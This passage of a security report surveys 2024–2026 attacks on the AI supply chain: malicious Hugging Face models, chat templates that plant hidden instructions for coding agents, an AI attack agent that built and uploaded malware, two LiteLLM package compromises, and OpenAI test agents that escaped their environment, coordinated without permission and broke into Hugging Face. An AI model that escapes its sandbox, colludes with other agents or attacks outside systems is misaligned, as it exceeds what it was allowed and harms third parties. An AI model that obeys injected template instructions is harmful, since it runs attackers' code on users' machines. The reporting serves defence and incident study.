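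ModelShield's later run found two more malicious models. antarge/minilm-finetuned was presented as MiniLM, a small model for comparing sentences, and started a command shell during loading. It had 126 downloads within an hour of upload. Most of these were probably automated, since an unknown account is unlikely to attract that many people so fast. afdafdfsd/aaaadsdf was presented as a Llama model. It searched the command history for passwords, examined the machine and opened a reverse shell.

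An attacker who wanted people to choose the model probably wouldn't have named it by mashing the keyboard. The name makes more sense if the intended victim was a computer service that loads any public model a customer specifies. The record the code searched belonged to root, the administrator account on Linux, which also suits a server better than a home laptop. This is a guess, since Ali and Case do not identify a target, but it would explain why some of these uploaders made no effort to make their models attractive.

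### A fake OpenAI release at the top of the trending list

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, had a much better lure. It copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model called Privacy Filter almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The one difference HiddenLayer found was that the copy told users to download the repository and run a script. Genuine releases often include setup scripts, so a user in a hurry had little reason to hesitate.

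The script first printed fake training results. It then called a function named as if it checked the files for damage, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could therefore change the malware at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore what came next. That script started the final program through a scheduled task disguised as part of the Edge browser's updater, then deleted the task. On Linux and Mac, the command failed silently.

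The final program was an infostealer, malware that steals data and sends it to its operator. It took saved logins and cookies from browsers, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, settings from file-transfer programs, and screenshots. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. The infostealer also checked for signs that an analyst was running it on a virtual machine, and tried to disable two Windows features that security products use to monitor programs.

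The attacker put as much effort into making the repository look popular as into the code. HiddenLayer examined the 667 accounts that had liked the repository and found that 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. The download count was probably inflated as well, and HiddenLayer published no count of infected machines, so the number of victims could be anywhere from none to thousands.

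The operation also included six other repositories, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Some of the same suspicious accounts followed anthfu, and the repositories contained nearly identical scripts that fetched their command from the same page. The repositories' names borrowed from popular models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude. The Hacker News (2026) also lists them, but it gives the same figures as HiddenLayer and adds no separate confirmation. Hugging Face did confirm to HiddenLayer that privacy-filter broke its rules, and it removed the repository.

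HiddenLayer also found that on 26 April one of the attacker's servers was distributing a different program, which contacted a control server already known from a fake package on npm, the public index of JavaScript software. HiddenLayer thinks the campaigns may be linked. Shared servers could mean that one group is attacking several communities, or that separate criminals are renting servers from the same supplier.

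Very little of this attack depended on AI. The same scripts and infostealer would have worked disguised as a video editor. The attacker was skilled at marketing and ordinary Windows malware, and used Hugging Face to reach developers whose machines are likely to hold valuable passwords.

### The Mir2k and timdedid models

The attack by an account called Mir2k in November 2026 did depend on how people run language models. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting, presumably to catch early searches. The other two were for "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Mir2k had attached an 11.47 MB Windows program after the weights in each GGUF file, in a part that loading programs never read, so the model ran normally. In one file Mir2k had also compressed the program so that a search for the usual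 marks of a Windows program would find nothing.

Published accounts differ on the timeline. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, whereas ThreatRoundup dates the creation of all 14 repositories to the 22nd. Both can be right if Mir2k added the files to the second repository later. 黃 writes that the files were completely clean at first, but the original report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), describes a trojan planted first and a chat template made malicious afterwards.

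On 26 November, Mir2k armed the attack by adding an instruction in French to the templates, telling the model to start every answer with one line of PowerShell. If the user pasted that line into Windows, it found the largest GGUF file in the Downloads folder, extracted the attached program and ran it. Mir2k changed the templates again that day so that the line searched all of the user's folders.

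Splitting the attack in this way made it harder to detect and block. Until 26 November, anyone who inspected the templates would have found nothing wrong. The malware was already on the disk, so the pasted command did not need to download anything, and a company filter that blocks suspicious downloads would not have stopped it. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files.

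The final step was much cruder. An unexplained command appeared at the top of every answer, even to a question about cooking, so a careful user had many chances to become suspicious. The attached program, ollie, was also uneven in quality. It stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, took pictures through the webcam and used idle machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. It hid its traffic in Tor, a network that conceals where data is going, and used a scheduled task every ten minutes to keep itself running. But its method for gaining administrator rights without the user's consent did not work.

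The three models from the other account, timdedid, had no program attached. When a message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download a script from a hacked website and run it out of sight. Coding agents often have permission to run commands, and some users let them do so without asking each time, in which case the victim would not have to paste or approve anything. Düzgün did not recover the script's next stage, so nobody has published what the attacker wanted from the victims' machines.

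The choice of model makes success less likely. All three repositories contained the same 1.7-billion-parameter copy of Qwen3, although one had "qwen3.8" in its name. Models this small are poor at operating a computer, so few people would give one control of a coding agent, and even then it might fail to carry out the hidden instruction. The trigger was also so common that many users would have set it off while testing the model, making discovery more likely.

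Malspark ran its scan on 26 November, the day Mir2k armed the templates. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports an independent check on 29 November that found all five repositories disabled, so the armed templates were available on Hugging Face for at most a few days. The copy of timdedid's model on Ollama was still available, with 173 downloads, and its digital fingerprint matched the file in Düzgün's report. Disabling a repository does not remove copies people have already downloaded. No infection from either account's models has been confirmed.

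Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, had already described poisoned templates as a threat to GGUF users, so neither attacker invented the idea. Finding it in use with live malware was new. Switching to safetensors would solve only half of the problem. As 黃 reports, that format has no room for an attached program, but a safetensors model still relies on a separate template file that an attacker can edit.

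### Models built by an AI agent

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's analysis of a stranger case from the same week. On 24 November a new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a supposed Llama model whose files held a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. JFrog used them to identify the uploader as ARTEX, an agent that uses a language model to carry out attacks. It was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. The leaked data included the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks.

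A user could trigger the fake Llama model's malicious code by loading the model with the option that lets its own Python files run, opening one of two harmful pickle files, or using a service that processed its chat template without restrictions. By default, recent versions of PyTorch refuse to load such pickles, and Hugging Face's standard library runs chat templates in a restricted environment. The model was therefore mainly a risk to users who had switched on the option to run its Python files, and to people running old or less secure software.

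The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a particular loading program would react. Five hours after its first attempt, it published mistral-7b-utterance. This model had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for model storage folders and for the settings of several database and messaging programs. ThreatRoundup thinks this combination points to one specific model-serving platform. If so, it is the best evidence of deliberate targeting in any of these cases.

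Both models sent stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers download models would probably already trust Hugging Face, so the traffic would look less suspicious than a connection to an unknown server. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

The person directing the agent remains unidentified. An authorised security test could have produced much of the same evidence, and some file names contained the word "evil", which would be a strange choice for an attacker trying to hide. However, the agent's leaked task list showed that it was also running a phishing server, which imitates a real site to collect passwords, and a pool of relays that disguise where traffic comes from. These look more like parts of a criminal operation, although a hired test team may use them too.

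JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the models. Within a few hours, the agent had made a second version aimed at a narrower target, which would once have required a person who understood model-serving systems. It also failed to protect its own secrets from the malware.

### Comparing the grades

The table shows how the main cases rate on the four tests that distinguish them. The resource levels are estimates based on the visible code and accounts. OC1 and OC2 are the two lowest levels on RAND's scale.

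| Case | Novelty | Concealment | Target | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI, reported February 2025 | A new way past one scanner | Over eight months online, but standard loading failed | None apparent | OC1 |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | A published weakness | Scanners missed it for three days; command in plain text | None apparent | OC1 |
| test-lora-weights, spring 2026 | None | Hugging Face flagged it | None apparent | OC1 |
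| privacy-filter, May 2026 | Familiar malware with a convincing imitation | Several layers, with the malware stored elsewhere | Windows users trying new models | OC2 |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | A known idea joined to real malware | Strong until the model printed the command | Windows users of uncensored models | OC2 |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Instructions meant for agents | Hidden from the user, readable in the template | Agents allowed to run commands | OC1 |
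| ARTEX, November 2026 | An AI agent did the work | No warning on the second model; leaked its own keys | Possibly one serving platform | OC1 to OC2 |

These attacks involved far less preparation than the XZ Utils backdoor. Mir2k spent four days between creating the repositories and arming the templates, while Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ. None of these uploaders published useful models for a year and built up a real following before adding a trap, as a patient attacker could have done.

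The resources column is the least certain. A criminal can buy a finished infostealer, in which case the code is weak evidence of the buyer's own ability. Similarly, whoever developed ARTEX bore the cost of building it, and its operator may have contributed only a short instruction and a payment for model use.

### Hosting abuse and agent skills

Some of the better-organised criminals on Hugging Face practise hosting abuse instead of uploading malicious models.

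The security company Bitdefender uncovered a campaign in which victims installed TrustBastion, a fake antivirus app for Android phones. The app claimed to find an infection and demanded an update, which it fetched from a repository on Hugging Face, a platform the victims may never have heard of. The update could take screenshots, show fake login pages for payment services and steal the phone's lock code. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that the repository accumulated more than 6,000 changes in under a month. When the repository disappeared, the same malicious code returned in a new one under the name Premium Club.

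The fake Roblox cheats of November 2026 were a larger operation. JFrog traced the 3,501 pages on Hugging Face to 175 accounts, most of them registered the previous year. The attackers linked the pages to at least 1,559 GitHub repositories, whose accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The links led to a fake download page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed an infostealer that took browser passwords and Roblox and Steam logins. TechRadar says JFrog saw at least three waves and thinks the attackers expected each one to last only a day or two. The trick played on victims was no cleverer than Mir2k's, but preparing accounts long in advance and replacing whole sets of pages takes more organisation than any of the malicious models required.

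Hosting abuse can also be more targeted. Cyber Security News describes a campaign, tracked by the security company Acronis, against Vietnamese financial organisations. A malicious shortcut file started a chain of scripts that fetched malware from a Hugging Face dataset repository while showing the victim a picture of a cat. In another campaign, a script stored on Hugging Face removed the label that makes Windows warn users about downloaded files, then installed a program posing as Windows Security. A company that allowed access to Hugging Face for its AI team would also have allowed these downloads.

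Some attacks use phishing pages instead of disguised malware. In October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 Hugging Face pages that imitated the login screens of 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*, 29 showed signs of having been built with DeepSite, the platform's tool for building websites from written descriptions. One fake Microsoft login took roughly 90 minutes of prompting to build. More than half of the pages had been online for over a year, but Aikido could not tell how many people had entered a password.

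Acronis also found abuse on ClawHub, a public directory of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give AI agents new abilities. A malicious skill resembles timdedid's template, because both give an attacker's instructions to an agent that can run commands. Malicious instructions are easier to hide in a skill, because a skill is supposed to tell the agent what to do and often has a good reason to run a script, whereas instructions in a chat template are out of place and an inspector can spot them. Skills are closer to software packages than to models, so the number of malicious skills is weak evidence of how many models are malicious.

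### What changed from 2024 to 2026

The biggest change is in what the attackers built. The nullifAI models and some of the models JFrog found in early 2024 opened a reverse shell, which is useful only if someone is at the other end to type commands. Privacy-filter and Mir2k used programs that collected and sent valuable data automatically, which suits a criminal who hopes for many victims. By late 2026 uploaders were also using parts of the AI supply chain that attackers had not used in the early cases, such as chat templates, coding agents and the internal layout of a model-serving platform.

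Among known attacks, discovery became faster. The nullifAI models lasted more than eight months, the fake Qwen2 model three days, and the ARTEX repositories less than a day.

The later attacks required more from their victims. Loading a pickle was enough to trigger the JFrog models of 2024. Privacy-filter worked only if the user ran a script, Mir2k only if they pasted a command, and timdedid only if an agent had permission to act. Safer defaults may be part of the reason, since an attacker who can no longer rely on the loading program has to persuade the user instead. But pickle attacks have not disappeared, as the fake Qwen2 model showed, and old software that still opens pickles remains in use.

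Where researchers could establish what the code took, it varied little from case to case. It was mostly browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets, and the passwords and keys that developers leave on their machines. None of the analyses describes an attempt to steal a company's unreleased model or to alter a model's weights so that it gave subtly wrong answers. Stolen credentials can still be very useful to a more ambitious attacker, because a developer's machine may hold the key used to publish a software package to thousands of other people.

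## Compromised AI software packages and release pipelines

An attacker who takes over a genuine software package reaches users who already trust it, many of whose machines download each new version automatically, whereas the people who uploaded malicious models had to get strangers to choose an unfamiliar file. Such pipeline compromises have probably reached far more machines than any known malicious model. The best documented are two attacks on the AI package LiteLLM, in March and October 2026.

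LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through a single interface. A firm can also run it as a gateway that all its staff and software use to reach those models. The gateway then holds the firm's API keys, the secret strings that AI companies use to identify and bill their customers.

### Why a trusted package reaches further

Python developers get most of their packages from PyPI, a public index. Developers can "pin" a package by telling the installer to accept only one named version, but many take the newest. Installing one package can also install others that it depends on. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that people could have received the malicious March versions through an agent framework, without choosing to install LiteLLM.

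According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and an estimated 40 to 50% of those installs took the newest version, whatever it was. The malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. At that rate, they would have matched the 2,428 downloads that malspark's five malicious models collected over several days in about three minutes. As with models, a download doesn't prove an infection, but nobody had to paste a command or give an agent permission to run one.

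Many of those installs happen on build systems, which hold the keys for publishing other software. A malicious package that runs there can steal those keys, and the attacker can then publish a malicious version of the next project. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials.

Attackers had already automated this cycle in ordinary software. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud v2 Campaign Spreads From npm to Maven, Exposing Thousands of Secrets* (2025) describes a worm that compromised more than 830 JavaScript packages in November 2025. It stole developers' publishing keys, used them to infect up to 100 more packages per victim, and affected over 28,000 code repositories.

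### Two earlier cases: torchtriton and Ultralytics

In December 2022, the test builds of PyTorch relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a different package under the same name to PyPI. The installer gave PyPI priority, so Linux users who installed a test build between 25 and 30 December got that package instead. The PyTorch team reported that it copied details of the machine, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out disguised as DNS lookups, which computers routinely use to find one another's addresses. Stable releases of PyTorch were not affected. A message attributed to the uploader later called the episode security research, but demonstrating the flaw did not require copying users' login keys.

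Ultralytics makes YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. In December 2024, an attacker published versions of its package that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. PyPI's analysis traced the first two malicious versions to the automated workflows that built the package. The attacker later released two more, using an old publishing token that the project had not revoked.

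### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner made by the company Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and then replaced its credentials over a few days. Aqua thinks the intruder could have used a key that still worked to steal the new credentials. On 19 March TeamPCP, a criminal group that had become prominent in late 2025, put malicious code into Trivy.

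Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* cites an estimate that this affected about 10,000 automated build workflows. LiteLLM's was one of them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that its pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version. The pipeline also ran every step, from security scan to publication, in one shared environment that held the permanent passwords for publishing releases. The scanner didn't need those passwords, but the malicious version could read them.

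At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. They uploaded version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. The public source code stayed clean, so comparing it with either package would have revealed the extra code, but few users make that comparison.

The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, databases and remote logins, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, citing the security company Endor Labs, adds that the malware also took cryptocurrency wallets, installed a lasting backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. In version 1.82.7, the malware started when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started,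 even if no program used LiteLLM.

The startup file exposed the attack by crashing machines. It launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was the first to report the attack, after it crashed his machine. Willison (2026) links to McMahon's minute-by-minute account, which shows that he used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the malware and decide whom to tell. Trend Micro commented that better code would have let the attackers keep stealing unnoticed.

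The attackers then made no attempt to stay hidden, which suggests they weren't trying to keep covert access to LiteLLM's code. According to Integrity360 (2026), at 12:44 they flooded the public discussion of the attack with automated messages and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. Proulx (2026) found that they also defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories, deleted 182 personal ones and made 70 private ones public.

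Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but that would mean they were gone by 11:19, half an hour before McMahon noticed anything. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI removed the versions itself and its figure fits the rest of the timeline.

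The attack did not affect anyone who used LiteLLM's cloud service, installed from the public source code, or stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. It also did not affect users of the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its keys, and brought in Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. It separated testing, scanning and publishing so that one bad component could no longer read everything, and pinned more of the tools it used. It released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

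TeamPCP's campaign went well beyond LiteLLM. The group had already hit tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, and Help Net Security reports that it probably also infected packages on npm with a self-spreading backdoor. The security company Aikido found that the group deployed a program to wipe machines in Iran. On 27 March, according to Datadog, the group compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone service. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine the compromised versions.

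### What is known about the victims

LiteLLM is the best-documented downstream victim of the Trivy compromise, because its managers have explained how the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM. There is less evidence about LiteLLM's own users, but Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, has confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise affected it. That confirmation does not establish how much the intruders took, and criminals advertising stolen data have a reason to exaggerate.

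In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organisations. The two companies may have worked from the same data, in which case the similar totals don't independently confirm each other. A link to a domain also doesn't prove that the organisation was broken into. One contractor's laptop might contain logins for several clients, and a stolen key is useless if its owner cancels it in time. Both totals are therefore counts of organisations whose data appeared in the stolen material, and only some of them may have suffered further harm.

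OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, gives a much larger figure of 434,000 affected software pipelines. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. The figure is more than three and a half times the number of downloads PyPI counted, so it is unlikely to be a count of pipelines that each downloaded the malicious package. It might include reused copies, repeated runs of the same pipeline, or pipelines compromised through Trivy.

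A figure of 500,000 exposed credentials has also circulated, but neither LiteLLM's nor PyPI's account of the attack includes it. The figure would require only about four credentials per download, and a developer's laptop can hold dozens of keys, so it could be right. But it is a poor measure of harm, because a build system that starts afresh for each job would send the same keys every time, and some of those keys would expire within the hour.

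### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared, and this time the project's own pipeline built, signed and published it. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security considers the attack separate from the one in March, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

LiteLLM's release pipeline was much better protected than in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that releases went through a private repository and used PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives a pipeline a short-lived pass for each release instead of a permanent password. LiteLLM also signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to a particular laptop in its office could publish.

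In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attacker's access to an old mistake. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. LiteLLM's team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but never revoked the master key.

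On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform. The platform had a GitHub login token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could make sensitive changes without being asked for a code.

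With this access, the attacker planted workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers. They proposed a change that would point the release pipeline at a malicious copy of LiteLLM, but could not get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protections and made the change directly. The pipeline now fetched its code from an account whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen.

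The rule about the office laptop should still have blocked the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week because customers needed frequent bug fixes. Under the relaxed rule, any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. According to LiteLLM's early updates, a third account was also used to delete the pipeline's records. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the laptop rule anyway. They think the attacker used several identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs.

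A signature shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether the pipeline used the right source code. An alert user might have noticed that the March release had bypassed the usual process, but the October release had gone through it. Comparing the October package with the public source code would still have revealed the compromise, as GMO Flatt found three files in the package that were missing from the source.

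Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes malware that used Python startup files to steal credentials and load code from elsewhere. GMO Flatt counted about 1,200 lines of code and 16 collection modules in the malware. It looked up a new control address every hour, so the attacker could change what infected machines did. It also had safeguards against running twice, which the March malware lacked.

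The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The attack exposed users of the public images, who had been safe in March, but not customers with access to LiteLLM's private enterprise registry.

The security company Wiz put PyPI downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, or about 470 a minute, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Another company, Socket, puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 2,300 a minute. This suggests that about a fifth of installs took the malicious version, compared with 40 to 50% in March. Some users may have learned to pin their versions, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different counts.

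PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version newer than, for example, three days. It would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, since neither malicious release lasted three hours on PyPI. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. A cooldown depends on someone else finding the malware first, and McMahon found it in March because he had installed it.

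The first explanations of the October attack were partly wrong. LiteLLM initially suspected that the attacker had entered an internal system through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. News reports from 22 October repeat that theory, but Jensen and Wang's account replaced it the next day.

After the attack, LiteLLM removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. It has since stopped storing a permanent key for signing releases. This guards against theft of the key, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker didn't need to steal the key.

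### Mistral's package

Attackers also compromised the Python package that developers use to call the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM told its users that version 2.4.6 of the package contained malicious code that ran as soon as a program loaded it. LiteLLM itself was not affected, because it contacts Mistral's service directly. Aikido discovered the attack on 11 May 2026. It was part of a wave called Mini Shai-Hulud, which also hit more than 170 npm packages and one other Python package. The breadth of the wave suggests that the attackers compromised whatever packages they could.

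### Grading the attacks

The table applies the five tests of sophistication to the cases with the fullest accounts. As before, the resource levels are estimates.

| Case | Access | Novelty | Concealment | Target | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | A free account and an unclaimed name | A trick public since 2021 | Five days; data disguised as DNS lookups | Linux users of PyTorch test builds | OC1 |
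| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The build workflows, then an old token | A known weakness in build workflows | Genuine pipeline, but a conspicuous miner | Anyone with computing power | OC1 to OC2 |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing keys stolen through Trivy | Ordinary malware carried from project to project | Crashed machines; open vandalism | Anyone with valuable keys | OC2 to OC3 |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Owner-level control of all repositories | The real pipeline fed from a look-alike account | Eleven days inside; official signature | Holders of cloud and AI keys | OC2, possibly OC3 |

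The October attacker is the most skilled of the four. They understood how LiteLLM approved its releases, tried a quiet method before a noisy one, and spread their actions over several accounts. They also had wider access than Jia Tan ever had to XZ. But Jia Tan worked for years to gain access, whereas the October attacker found a key that LiteLLM had left active for more than four months, then spent eleven days preparing.

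TeamPCP's strengths were speed and reach. It went from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days, and Endor Labs counted five software distribution systems in a campaign lasting about a month. The campaign was probably the work of several people, or of one person with a lot of automation. The malware was less impressive, because the attackers released it with a bug that a single test run might have revealed.

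Three of these incidents involved keys that should no longer have worked. Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly, Ultralytics left an old token in place, and LiteLLM forgot to revoke its master key. Using such a key takes persistence and some knowledge of how projects publish software, but not a new technique or a large budget. An attacker therefore doesn't need to be highly sophisticated to reach tens of thousands of machines.

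### Were the attackers after AI?

The attackers probably chose LiteLLM in March to reach the credentials stored alongside it. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, noted that TeamPCP had targeted two security scanners and then an AI gateway, all of which tend to run where valuable credentials are kept. Telnyx, which has little to do with AI, fits the same explanation. The March malware collected whatever credentials it could find, and these included AI keys only because developers often store them in the same places.

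The October attacker was much more interested in AI. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker searched LiteLLM's systems mainly for keys to AI companies' services. The attacker's malware looked for the login files of the coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the stored AI keys from each gateway's database. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of other reports, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connected this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at a victim's expense.

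That makes access to AI models worth stealing, like computing power or a bank login. Stealing access is different from attacking the models themselves, and none of these accounts describes an attacker altering a model. LiteLLM contains no weights, so changing the package alone could not have changed a model's weights. The attackers could run any code on the gateway, so they could have used it to rewrite users' questions or the models' answers, but the investigators describe only theft and remote control.

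Their findings are weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, because they examined the malicious packages and LiteLLM's own systems, not every model that victims later trained or published. If a stolen key also let someone upload new weights to a company's model repository, any tampering would show up in that company's records, perhaps months later.

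## Intrusions and sabotage at AI companies

The LiteLLM attackers reached users through one software package. Someone inside a company that trains or hosts models could reach more people, because an altered model would go out under the company's name to everyone who uses it. In the best-documented intrusion of this kind, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

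OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent gets software with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

According to OpenAI, two models powered the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with stronger safeguards. The other, which was used for most of the intrusion, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release.

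*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts had described a single agent. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

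Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company found the agents' logs on an outside system they had used as a base, then matched the logs with its own records. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze.

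| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base and channels for passing commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for a way in; finding exposed passwords of Hugging Face users |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Malicious datasets, first commands on Hugging Face's servers, administrator rights |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network; copying private files |
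| 13 July | 1,130 | Trying to change source code; losing access |

Hugging Face's servers have to open datasets that strangers upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded one whose settings pointed to files on the server, and the server returned them as if they were ordinary data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, these files contained passwords, access keys and part of the processing service's source code. A second flaw made the server treat a text field as an instruction, and that afternoon the agents used it to run their own commands. The dataset targeted Hugging Face itself, unlike the malicious models that outsiders upload through the same public feature to target the site's users.

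The agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. OpenAI calculates that they took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face had mistakenly made this much easier by letting one internal service use the same powerful credential for several clusters, so stealing it once gave access to all of them. Another stolen key let outside machines join the company's private network, and the agents used it to register their own devices 181 times, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

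Some defences worked. The main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so two attempts to access it failed. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of passwords and keys, but the agents read one file that contained 136 keys.

Hugging Face's monitoring system connected several weak signals and identified an attack, but it did not rate the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff immediately. The company cut the agents off on 13 July. The attack had slowed by then because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had stopped running around the start of 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many stopped at once.

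The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to one of its own ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. On 21 July OpenAI named its own models as the source of the attack.

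OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of tests. On 27 June, for example, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

### What the agents took and what they changed

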